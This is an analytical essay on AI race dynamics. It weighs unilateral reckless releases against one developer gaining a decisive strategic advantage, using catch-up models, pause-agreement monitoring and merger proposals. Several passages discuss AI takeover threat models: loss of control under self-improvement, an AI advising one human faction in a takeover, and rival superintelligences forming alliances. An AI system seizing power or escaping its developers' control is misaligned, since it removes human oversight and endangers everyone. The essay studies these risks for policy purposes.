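
An analyst can start by estimating how much more the winner gains than the runner-up. If customers change suppliers whenever a better model appears, a lead brings only a few months of extra sales. Epoch AI has recorded short leads since GPT-4, which suggests this pattern. Developers will see a much larger gain if they expect recursive self-improvement to make the next lead permanent. They will act on that belief even if it is wrong, so their spending plans and internal forecasts are better evidence than past sales.

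In late 2026 developers can test each other's released models within hours but have to guess at unreleased ones, so they know who was ahead at the last launch but not who will be ahead at the next. If a company shortens its safety tests after a rival's launch, the known closeness of their models is probably driving the race. If it shortens them because of a rumour, fear of hidden progress is the more likely cause, and more disclosure could help.

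The risk also depends on how much time a developer saves by skipping safety work. Suppose capability alone could put the strongest of five developers up to eight months ahead of the weakest. Suppose also that enmity is at its maximum and each developer knows only its own capability. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster is then 1.6 per cent if dropping all precautions saves one month (m = 8), and 83 per cent if it saves eight months (m = 1). Faster safety tests can therefore reduce the risk as much as a merger would.

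Finally, the right assumption depends on whose system could cause the disaster. Several laboratories now run models of similar strength at once, and an accident at any of them could do harm before anyone has won. The assumption that only the winner matters therefore fits poorly, unless the first system to pass some threshold could quickly stop all the others. Polborn's common danger level fits best if the laboratories' methods are so similar that their systems would fail in the same way. If their systems could fail separately, extra competitors add to the total risk even when each becomes more careful.

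## How to estimate the chance that one actor gains a decisive advantage

A developer can have the best model in the world and still be unable to dominate anyone. Its lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage only if the answers to four questions all favour it:

1. How far ahead is the leader, and how long would rivals need to catch up?
2. How fast does technology advance while the lead lasts?
3. Can the leader turn better AI into military or economic power?
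4. Can rivals stop it?

An analyst can estimate the probability that each answer favours the leader, assuming the earlier ones did, and multiply the four probabilities. Moderate differences at each step can produce a large difference in the result. If each probability is 80 per cent, the chance of a decisive advantage is 41 per cent. If each is 50 per cent, it is 6 per cent.

### How far ahead the leaders are

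Leads among public models are short. According to Epoch AI, no developer has held a lead of more than about three months since GPT-4, and American models led Chinese models by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI leads don't last long enough to justify sacrificing safety rules. The paper's main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This shows that a lead can disappear quickly, but not that it always will, and gaps shrink on any test where both sides approach full marks.

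Unreleased models matter more here than public ones because a laboratory would use its best internal model to speed up its own research. The true lead could therefore be longer or shorter than the lead between public models.

### How the number of developers affects the lead

Suppose that each of n developers has a capability drawn at random from a fixed range, with every value equally likely. For the leader to be ahead by more than a share g of the range, all the others must fall at least that far below it. If the leader is at x, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of this is (x − g)^(n − 1). Adding up over every possible x, and over the n developers who could be the leader, gives

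P(lead greater than g) = (1 − g)^n

The average lead is 1/(n + 1) of the range.

| Developers | Chance that the lead exceeds 30% of the range | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 33% of the range |
| 3 | 34% | 25% |
| 5 | 17% | 17% |
| 10 | 3% | 9% |

This supports the common view that having few developers makes a large lead more likely. It also shows that losing one developer matters more when few remain. Going from three developers to two adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a large lead, while going from ten to nine adds about one point.

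This result depends heavily on the fixed range. With an upper limit on capability, extra developers crowd together just below it. An exponential distribution has no upper limit, and under it most developers are weak and a few are very strong. The chance that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by more than the average capability is then 37 per cent, whether there are two developers or two hundred. An extra developer may close in on the leader or pull far ahead of everyone, and in this distribution the two effects cancel out.

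The scores from late 2026 do not show which pattern is closer to reality. Of the 13 developers with a model at 30 points or more, seven are within five points of the bottom, which looks like a long tail, but the top three are closer together than a long tail would suggest, within four points of one another.

The number of developers is a poor substitute for measuring the lead. Among ten developers, one might score 90 out of 100 for capability and the other nine below 40, while a field of two might score 90 and 88. Developers also copy one another, so their capabilities are not random draws. Copying helps followers catch up with the leader, and how much it helps determines how long a lead lasts.

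### How long a follower needs to catch up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower. The follower's own research adds an amount *a* to its capability each month. Diffusion from the leader also closes a share δ of the capability gap, G:

follower's speed = a + δG

Suppose the follower is six months behind and both countries advance by 1 unit a month, so the gap is 6 units. The follower's own research supplies 0.2 units a month and diffusion supplies the other 0.8, which makes δ about 13 per cent. Now the leader stops. At first the follower still gains 1 unit a month, but as the gap narrows it has less left to copy. It closes the first 3 units in just under four months and needs another eight for the rest. The general formula is

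catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

which gives 12 months here, twice the lag.

Gan's full version also lets the follower's research speed up as its compute grows and its models improve. In that version, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion.

Gan calculated the 81 per cent as the diffusion share that would make a six-month lag consistent with a 12-month catch-up time, taking both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured the share. The result is sensitive to the lag. With a 12-month catch-up time, the simple formula gives a diffusion share of 94 per cent for a four-month lag and 58 per cent for an eight-month one. The model is therefore not evidence that American developers could stop for a year and stay ahead, but it explains why a follower that relies on copying may be further behind the leader than its lag suggests.

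The follower is six months behind throughout the table, but how it makes progress varies. In the last column, both countries pause for two years while their compute keeps growing, and then the follower secretly restarts.

| Follower's initial progress | Catch-up time now | Catch-up time after a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 81% from diffusion | 12.0 months | 5.7 months |
| 61% from diffusion | 9.1 months | 3.6 months |
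| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 months | 2.6 months |
| All from its own research | 6.0 months | 1.7 months |
| All from its own research, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |

A follower with equal compute needs less than six months because it now has more compute than the leader had when making the same progress. An analyst judging how secure a lead is should therefore ask how the follower has kept up. Chinese developers have stayed closer to the frontier than their revenue would predict, partly because of open weights and distillation, so their situation may be closer to the top row than the bottom one.

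A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the example with the 6-unit gap, the follower never overtakes a leader that keeps moving at 0.2 units a month, a fifth of its normal pace. But the gap shrinks, so the leader has less time if it later has to stop completely.

A follower that passes the leader would not necessarily become dominant, because it would then have nobody to copy. Gan describes a case where the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower does not. The follower gets ahead, but the leader restarts and reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's full speed.

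Better security could lengthen a lead. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5, so neither change extends the lead to many years.

### What a lead of months is worth

If technology advances faster than usual, a short lead contains more progress:

lead in ordinary years = lag in years × speed-up

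MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than human research effort, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Once AI's cognitive work rivals that of all human researchers, total research effort would start to grow at roughly AI's rate. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments to lag.

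The next step is to decide how large a lead, in years of ordinary progress, would be decisive. Ten years could be enough at sea in the nineteenth century, when iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost over 3,000.

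If a 30-year lead is enough to defeat everyone else, a leader would need to be three years ahead when technology advances ten times faster than usual. Today's lags are much shorter. At that speed, a seven-month lag equals about six years of progress at the usual pace, and a three-month lag equals two and a half. For the lead to reach 30 years, technology would have to advance about 50 times faster than usual with a seven-month lag, or 120 times faster with a three-month lag. So a century of progress in a decade would not be enough for a decisive advantage unless the leader also pulled further ahead once the speed-up began.

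Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in 1991. He thinks a lead of months could be enough if AI improves itself very quickly, because the leader might then have far superhuman systems while its rivals' were still roughly human-level.

Gan's equations show how this could happen. On Gan's scale, 0 is a system that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 is a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1 and covers the second half of that distance in the last three. If both countries race at full speed, the follower is about five months behind when the leader finishes, a month less than at the start. But by then the follower has covered only about 35 per cent of the distance, and the gap in capability is eleven times as large as it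 was at the start.

The calculation assumes that research with the final system is ten times as productive as research with the first, given the same compute. If improvements become harder to find as AI advances, the gap grows much less.

### Evidence on recursive self-improvement

So far, there is only weak evidence that automated AI research gives the leader a growing advantage. If it already did, the leader's margin should be widening, but the leader kept changing in the public rankings of autumn 2026. The effect could still be building in unreleased models, where it would appear first.

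Limited compute may also slow self-improvement. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to growth in research compute. Under Tadepalli's formula for software progress, if AI systems increased a laboratory's research labour tenfold without any increase in compute, progress would be about 3.5 times faster. A tenfold speed-up would take 66 times as much labour. If the formula is roughly right, a laboratory cannot get far ahead of rivals with similar compute just by automating its researchers.

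A follower may even be able to use the leader's own model to catch up. If a laboratory uses each model to help build the next and sells access to all of them, a rival can skip several generations by buying access to the latest model and using it to help build the next one. The rival then avoids the expense of developing all the models the leader has already built.

To prevent this, the leader can keep its best systems for its own research, sell weaker ones and limit how much any customer can use. This reduces the revenue a company needs to pay for its compute. The leader also has to stop anyone from stealing the model weights.

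### Secrecy against the rest of the world

A leader that keeps its discoveries secret may be able to gain a decisive advantage without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. A common objection to the possibility of a decisive advantage is that no single project can innovate that fast. Suppose a leading laboratory makes 12 discoveries a month, each of ten rivals makes 10, and all of them keep their discoveries secret. After a year the leader has 144 discoveries to work with and each rival has 120. The rivals have made 1,200 in total, but none can use the others' work, so the leader's margin over each rival keeps growing.

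The argument fails if the rivals trade discoveries. Even two of them could share 240, and all ten could share 1,200, while the leader would have only its own 144. A laboratory that hoards its discoveries also gives up what it could get in exchange for them. Trade therefore puts any laboratory that works alone at a disadvantage when progress is spread over many developers.

The number of developers matters in a second way, because a coalition against the leader requires at least two rivals who are willing to share their discoveries. They may be unwilling, since each member would also be helping a competitor, and if the coalition leaked, the leader would get its discoveries too.

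### From better AI to power over others

Even a leader with far better AI would have to convert it into power. Amadori and colleagues list ways that people who believe in a decisive advantage expect this to happen, including new weapons of mass destruction, defences against existing ones, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and swarms of autonomous drones. Aschenbrenner adds robot factories that could produce millions of missile interceptors.

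Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a lead in AI would quickly bring military dominance. They cite research which found that countries seldom gained such dominance quickly from earlier general-purpose technologies. Military strength depends largely on having many weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than other areas of AI, so a leader might design superior drones long before it could build enough of them.

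They also question whether any single step in capability would be decisive. An actor with very advanced AI might easily defeat an opponent with today's AI, but not one whose systems were only a step or two behind.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors could locate even the quietest submarines and that tiny drones could sabotage an enemy's missiles before launch. Two guests on a podcast episode presented by Luisa Rodriguez think these methods are unlikely to be reliable enough. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and nobody can rehearse a first strike or a cyberattack on the real target. The guests see an attack on the networks that connect leaders to weapons as the most plausible route. Even a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would not change the stakes, because a country with 1,000 warheads would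 still have 50.

The attacking government also has to be almost certain in advance that its plan will work, because it expects to lose several cities if it is wrong. Superior technology might give it a good chance of success without giving it that certainty. This seems a strong argument against a decisive advantage over nuclear powers, but it does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons.

A leader might also gain power without a technological contest. In the comments on KatjaGrace's post about Bostrom's book, one participant cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that smallpox and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have local allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

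All of these routes require the leader to control its own systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very fast self-improvement, which would widen a lead the most, also makes loss of control more likely. In that case the AI, rather than the company or country that built it, may become dominant. An estimate of a human actor's chance of gaining a decisive advantage has to exclude those cases and count them as a separate danger.

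### What rivals can do about it

A country that expects to be dominated has strong reasons to act before the leader is ready. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* criticises plans for an American bid for dominance because they treat the rest of the world as passive. Its main examples of rivals reacting are the nuclear arms race and the space race.

Rivals' easiest response is probably to steal the leader's model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security, of which only the highest can withstand a determined attack by a leading state. In 2025 observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching four or five was likely to take more than a few months. AI may help defenders as much as attackers, so this could change. But a leader that wants a decisive advantage has to keep its weights safe for as long as it takes to turn its lead into power.

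Rivals could also sabotage or bomb data centres. One proposal would turn this threat into stable deterrence, in which each major power holds back because it expects the others to disable any project that aims at superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might work for a while. But algorithms and chips would keep improving until a dangerous project no longer needed a large, visible data centre. A country might also strike the wrong target and start a war.

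An agreement to pause is the peaceful alternative, and Gan's model shows what limits how long it can last. Both countries stop improving their AI and continue safety research, but either could secretly restart. Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that secretly restarts gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time, but if monitors catch it in time, both race and it gets 1. A 32 per cent chance of being caught is therefore enough to deter cheating, because cheating then averages 2.5 points, the same as complying.

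The time available to catch a cheat shrinks during the pause, because compute keeps growing and a secret programme that starts later needs less time to reach the frontier. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Monitoring therefore has to become faster, which makes it more expensive. In month 18.9, the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, and monitoring then costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

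| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The response to cheating takes an extra month | 14.8 |
| 41% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never starts |

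Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and does not offer the dates as forecasts. The dates depend heavily on the assumed risk of catastrophe. If the agreement game uses the 75 per cent risk from the underlying scenario, racing is at first so dangerous that neither side could credibly threaten to resume it after catching the other cheating. The agreement can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

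The last two rows show a tradeoff when two countries are closely matched. Neither has much of a lead, which can make a decisive advantage less likely today. But each has less time to respond if the other cheats on an agreement to prevent such an advantage, which can make the agreement harder to keep.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted just over four years, longer than any recent lead in AI, but did not lead to world domination. In June 1948, during the monopoly, the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin and kept them closed for almost a year.

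The United States did well on the first of the four questions and badly on the others. Its lead was long, although Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project helped shorten it. Nuclear technology did not improve fast enough in those years to make the lead decisive. Most early bombs had a yield of around 20 kilotons, the country had few of them at first, and bombers had to carry each one past Soviet air defences. The Soviet Union also had a huge army in the middle of Europe, so it could retaliate without nuclear weapons.

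But the United States never tried to conquer the world, so the case cannot show that an attempt would have failed. One participant in KatjaGrace's discussion suggested that caution explains a lot, since a government that saw an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would not take the gamble, though an AI system with different goals might. The monopoly is therefore better evidence that an actor may not use a large advantage than that such an advantage cannot exist.

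AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that favour the leader. Unlike a bomb, an AI system can help design its successor. Its owner can also run as many copies as the available chips allow, whereas each new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium. But easy copying also helps thieves. After stealing bomb designs, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, while someone who steals a model's weights can use them as soon as they have enough chips.

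### Companies and states

A company would find it much harder than a state to gain and keep a decisive advantage, because it depends on chips, electricity and courts that governments control. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought that a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize everyone else's.

The discussion started from the estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Budgets have grown since then. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, so by the same calculation it would need to become about 250 times more productive. That is still an enormous increase, and it would not give the company military forces.

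States have armies and can use taxes to fund a secret project for years, whereas a company that keeps its best systems to itself loses revenue and eventually needs new investors. A state can also take over a leading laboratory. A company's most plausible way to gain a decisive advantage is therefore to partner with its home government or gain influence over it.

The number of actors also depends on whether we count companies or states. The three leading American laboratories are closely matched, and the leader is only a few weeks or months ahead. If the American government took control of all three, the competition would be between two countries, and the United States would lead by seven months, the average lag of Chinese models. Competition between companies in one country protects the rest of the world only while those companies remain separate.

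### A worked estimate

The table combines the formula for the lead with two sets of guesses about the other three probabilities. The cautious set assumes a 40 per cent chance that progress is fast enough, a 50 per cent chance that the leader can turn its AI into power and a 30 per cent chance that rivals fail to stop it. The other set puts all three at 80 per cent. A lead counts as large enough if it exceeds 30 per cent of the range.

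| Actors | Large enough lead | Decisive advantage, cautious guesses | Decisive advantage, 80% guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 2.9% | 25% |
| 5 | 17% | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Reducing the field from five actors to two roughly triples the risk in both columns, while moving from the cautious guesses to the other guesses multiplies it by more than eight. Someone unsure how fast self-improving AI would advance, or whether nuclear deterrence would survive it, therefore learns more by studying those questions than by counting developers more precisely.

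The threefold increase could also be too high or too low. If capabilities have a long tail, losing three developers may not change the lead. But the table also keeps the rivals' chance of stopping the leader constant, and a lone rival would have nobody with whom to pool discoveries or share the burden of resisting.

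## How to weigh the two risks against each other

When there are fewer actors, it is less likely that one of them will act unilaterally but, on the usual assumptions, more likely that the leader will be far ahead. One way to compare the two risks is to add them up for different numbers of actors. The table below does this with invented values, which illustrate the reasoning and are not forecasts.

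### Adding up the two risks

The first three columns of results assume that actors judge independently, that the harmful step has V = −1, and that a lead is large if it exceeds 30 per cent of the range of capability. Each total measures expected harm, counting each of the two outcomes as one unit, so it is not a probability and can exceed 1.

| Actors | Someone takes the step | Leader has a large lead | Total | Total if V = −2 | Total if V = −1 and errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
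|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.57 |

On the first set of assumptions, the total is lowest with four actors, but it hardly changes between two and six.

If the step is more obviously harmful, or better safety tests halve the actors' errors, then V = −2 and the lowest point moves to about eight actors. Each extra actor then adds only about two percentage points to the chance of a mistake, so the field can grow further before the added risk outweighs the benefit of closer competition.

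If actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten actors do about as well as five. Errors could be this correlated if laboratories rely on the same safety tests and hire from the same small group of researchers. The sixth to tenth laboratories then add fewer new misjudgements, but they still compete with the leader.

Some evidence supports a correlation of about this size, but it comes from AI models, not laboratories. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 language models approve or reject items such as computer programs and solutions to mathematical problems. For open-weight models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.58 when the right answer was to approve and 0.60 when it was to reject. Estimating the two cases separately avoided the main flaw in Spiro's figure of 0.77. When they ran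 the same model repeatedly, the correlation was usually close to 1, so five laboratories that let one AI model decide on their releases would be close to a single actor.

The table keeps the size of a decisive lead fixed, and a different size can change the pattern. If a lead of 10 per cent of the range is enough, the total with V = −1 and independent errors is 1.10 for two actors, 1.18 for seven and 1.09 for twenty, so a medium-sized field is worst. If capabilities have a long tail, the chance of a large lead may not depend on the number of actors. If so, extra actors only add misjudgements, and the smallest field is safest.

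This analysis doesn't give a single best number of actors, because the number that minimizes the combined risk depends on facts nobody has measured and differs from one step to another. If the same five laboratories faced an obviously dangerous release in March and one whose danger was uncertain in April, the best number in the table would be different for each.

Halving the errors of all five actors would lower the first total from 0.75 to 0.28, which no change in their number can match.

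### Setting the weights

Equal weights are only a starting point, because they treat the chance of a large lead, shown in the third column, as if it were the chance of domination. To dominate, the leader also needs fast enough progress, a way to turn AI into power, and rivals who fail to stop it. Under the cautious guesses in the estimate of decisive advantage, only 6 per cent of large leads become decisive, compared with 51 per cent if each of these three conditions has an 80 per cent chance.

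The total should therefore be

expected harm = A × P(someone takes the step) + B × c × P(large lead)

where A and B are the harm from each outcome and c is the chance that a large lead becomes decisive. Only the ratio (B × c)/A affects which number of actors is best. With V = −1 and independent errors, the best number of actors is two if the ratio is 0.5, four if it is 1, eight if it is 2 and ten if it is 3. (These results leave out a field of one, which has no second actor to measure the lead against.)

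Suppose two people agree that domination would be ten times as bad as the harmful step. One accepts the cautious guesses, gets a ratio of 0.6, and should prefer two actors. The other accepts the 80 per cent guesses, gets a ratio of about 5, and should prefer thirteen. They disagree about whether a lead can be turned into power, so arguing about how bad domination is would not settle their disagreement.

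**Severity.** Expert surveys give limited help with A and B. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, three of which are relevant here.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | With practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
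| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The first two figures are close, and their margins of error overlap. But they already combine how likely a harm is with how bad it is, so using them as weights would count likelihood twice. The survey's highest category of harm includes permanent authoritarian rule along with anything that causes at least 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Someone who thinks so should give domination a much higher weight than the survey suggests.

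A unilateral step deserves fairly low weight if its developer can reverse it. Publishing model weights is irreversible, but the harm depends on how much earlier it makes a capability available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models. If that gap holds, publishing the best closed model would give everyone its capabilities about three months early. The risk from publishing it therefore deserves less weight, but it is not negligible, because attackers could do irreversible damage in three months.

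Domination may be harder to undo. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives three reasons. If machines do all economic and military work, strikes and uprisings lose their force. An AI-run government could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator dies. And if one power rules everywhere, no foreign rival is left to overthrow it.

The danger of a decisive strategic advantage depends on the kind of actor that would use it to dominate others, and that actor is probably worse than the average developer. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025) applies this reasoning to people and AIs. People willing to seize power are more likely to be ruthless or vengeful. An AI that seized power would be one whose safety training had failed, and its values are harder to predict than a person's. Forethought leans towards thinking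 that a human takeover would be worse, partly because developers can reward an AI for good behaviour far more consistently than society rewards people. It describes the paper as a rough research note and concedes that future models may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness.

The weight on domination should reflect how much worse it is than a world of several armed rivals, which is also dangerous, rather than a peaceful one. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare a future with one superintelligent AI system to a future with many. If each system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single system gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of a good ruler. With many systems, about a tenth would be on humanity's side and could form alliances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many systems, but people could die in the crossfire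 if those systems fought each other endlessly.

### When the two risks do not trade off

The calculation so far assumes that changing the number of actors lowers one risk and raises the other, but in several situations it doesn't.

The hope of dominating can itself lead an actor to act recklessly. Suppose two actors each overestimate the value of a risky training run by 0.5 because it might give them a permanent lead. At V = −1, the chance that at least one of them starts the run is then 52 per cent, almost as high as the 58 per cent for five actors without that temptation. The chance that one actor gains a large lead is also much higher with two actors than with five.

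Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions used to justify racing to superintelligence also imply that the race is dangerous. Racing makes sense only if the system would improve too suddenly for rivals to keep up and could defeat nuclear deterrence. Such a system would also be the hardest to control, and rivals would have the strongest reason to attack before it was finished. Even if the project succeeded, whoever controlled the system could overpower their own country's institutions. Someone who doubts that the advantage would be decisive can reject these conclusions, but then has much less reason to race.

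Making the prize for winning smaller can therefore reduce both risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. The less the winner gains over the loser, the less the two states need to fear a catastrophe for both to prefer pausing. An agreement to share the benefits of advanced AI would make the prize smaller without changing the number of actors. It might not stop every race, since in some versions of the model the leader pauses while the follower keeps going in the hope of overtaking it.

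Both risks can also be high at once because different actors create them. Of the 13 developers able to release a model scoring 30 points or more in late 2026, only three were close to the frontier. Adding the table's second-column value for 13 actors to its third-column value for three gives 0.89 + 0.34 = 1.23, which is higher than the total in any row.

On the other hand, a reckless release can prevent domination. If an employee publishes the leader's best model, rivals with enough chips can match it at once. Suppose the harmful step is a release of weights and any release wipes out the lead. A large lead then survives only if nobody releases, so the chance of one falls from 49 to 35 per cent with two actors and from 17 to 7 per cent with five. The total of the two risks is then lowest with three actors instead of four. This correction overstates the effect of a release, because a release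 by a developer in fifth place would not help anyone catch the leader, and the leader would still have its unreleased models and its chips.

Even a sole developer takes the harmful step 16 per cent of the time at V = −1, so reducing the field to one does not remove unilateralist risk. The sole developer's judgement may also get worse without competitors. Forethought notes that competitors have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. If losing that scrutiny made the sole developer's errors one and a half times as large, its chance of taking the step would rise from 16 to 25 per cent, close to the 29 per cent for two developers with errors of the original size. It would also have no rival to limit its power.

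Finally, a government can reduce the number of independent decisions without merging laboratories. Suppose five laboratories need one regulator's permission for a dangerous step, and the regulator is as likely to err as any one laboratory, but errs independently of them. The step happens only if at least one laboratory wants it and the regulator wrongly agrees. At V = −1, the first has a 58 per cent chance and the second 16 per cent, so the chance of both is about 9 per cent. The five laboratories still compete, so the chance of a large lead stays at 17 per cent, and the total falls from 0.75 to 0.26.

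Those figures are optimistic. A regulator that sees only the laboratories' own test results will make many of the same mistakes they do, and a laboratory abroad does not need its permission. If two countries each had five laboratories and a regulator of this kind, the chance that someone took the step would be about 18 per cent. That is double the figure for one country but far below the 82 per cent for ten laboratories without regulators. 80,000 Hours adds that government oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. The risk from officials is lower if the regulator can only forbid specified steps than if it can also direct the laboratories' work.

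### What to measure first

Four measurements would do more to settle a dispute about the number of actors than another estimate of the number itself.

- **Correlation of judgement.** Laboratories could judge the same set of possible releases separately, before they confer. Past cases with known outcomes would show whether they make the same mistakes. If they do, merging them would remove few independent errors.
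- **The gap between first and second.** This should be in months and should include unreleased models. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leading AI system wins if it can attack in less time than its rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to build a defence. With a lag of three months and a defence that takes two, an attack that takes four months succeeds and one that takes six fails. The number of weaker rivals further behind does not enter into it.
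- **The speed of diffusion.** The lag should be for the skill that could do the harm, since open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general capability.
- **Outside power to stop a step.** An analyst should find out who can legally halt a training run or a release, how quickly they would learn of it, and whether they have evidence that does not come from the developer.

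## How to judge a proposal to merge or add developers

A government can change the number of developers directly, by merging laboratories or paying for a new one, or indirectly, through rules on licences, chips or open-weight models. Four questions help in judging any such proposal:

1. Which count changes? Merging the leading laboratories reduces the number that can train the best model, but not the number abroad that can release a slightly weaker one.
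2. Whose lead changes? A merger may remove the leader's closest rival, lengthen one country's lead over another, or both.
3. How will rivals respond? They may copy the proposal, speed up, steal the results or attack, and any of these can undo the expected benefit.
4. Which checks remain? Competitors, customers, courts and inspectors can all restrain a developer, but a government can abolish an inspector more easily than a competitor.

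The table gives answers to the first two questions for four proposals, each applied to the developers of late 2026. It uses the earlier formulas for both risks, with V = −2 and a large lead again set at 30 per cent of the range of capability.

| Proposal | Developers able to release a model at 30 points or more | Chance that one misjudges the release | Developers near the frontier | Chance of a large lead |
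|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 13 | 26% | 3 | 34% |
| Two of the three leaders merge | 12 | 24% | 2 | 49% |
| All six American developers merge | 8 | 17% | 1 | No close rival left |
| A new project follows the leaders | 14 | 28% | 3 | 34% |
| A new project reaches the frontier | 14 | 28% | 4 | 24% |

Even a merger of all six American developers would leave seven Chinese developers that could each release a capable model without asking anyone. The merger would cut the chance of a misjudged release by about a third and remove all of the leader's close competitors.

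### A single Western project

Calls for one national project come from people with different aims. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wants to beat China. According to Katzke and Futerman, its 2024 report recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to stop oligarchs from controlling a technology he calls a weapon of mass destruction. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies of this kind are misdirecting AI policy.

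The best argument for one project is that fewer laboratories would risk losing control of a very powerful system. A single failure might be enough for a catastrophe. By the earlier formula for accidents, if five laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 23 per cent.

But having several laboratories also means having several attempts to build such systems safely. If each has a 30 per cent chance of finding a reliable method, the chance that at least one of five finds it is 83 per cent. The discovery helps the others only if it comes in time and its owner shares it, which a company may not want to do. The argument for one project is therefore strongest if the first failure would be fatal and laboratories keep their safety methods secret.

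Thieves also have more targets when there are several laboratories. If three laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent yearly chance of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 27 per cent, so a single project is safer only if its own risk is lower than that. Forethought expects a single project to have better defences, with government help, but also to attract more serious attacks, perhaps before those defences are ready. A very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than the laboratories it replaced. Forethought does not conclude whether merging would improve security overall, and notes that a government could provide or require strong security at several laboratories without merging them.

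The clearest benefit of a single project is less racing between Western companies. Even this benefit may be modest, because teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies too.

The effect on racing with China is much harder to predict. If three equal laboratories pooled their researchers and research compute, the merged project would advance three times as fast as each did alone, according to Tadepalli's formula for software progress. That would fall to about twice as fast if bureaucracy halved its staff's productivity. Both figures are probably too high, because the laboratories already learn from one another.

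If centralising doubled the American pace and China did not respond, a seven-month lead would grow within a year to 19 months of progress at the old pace. The United States could then slow down for safety work and still keep a lead. But if China doubled its pace too, the gap would stay at seven months of progress at the old pace, which China would now cover in three and a half months, so the lead would halve in calendar time.

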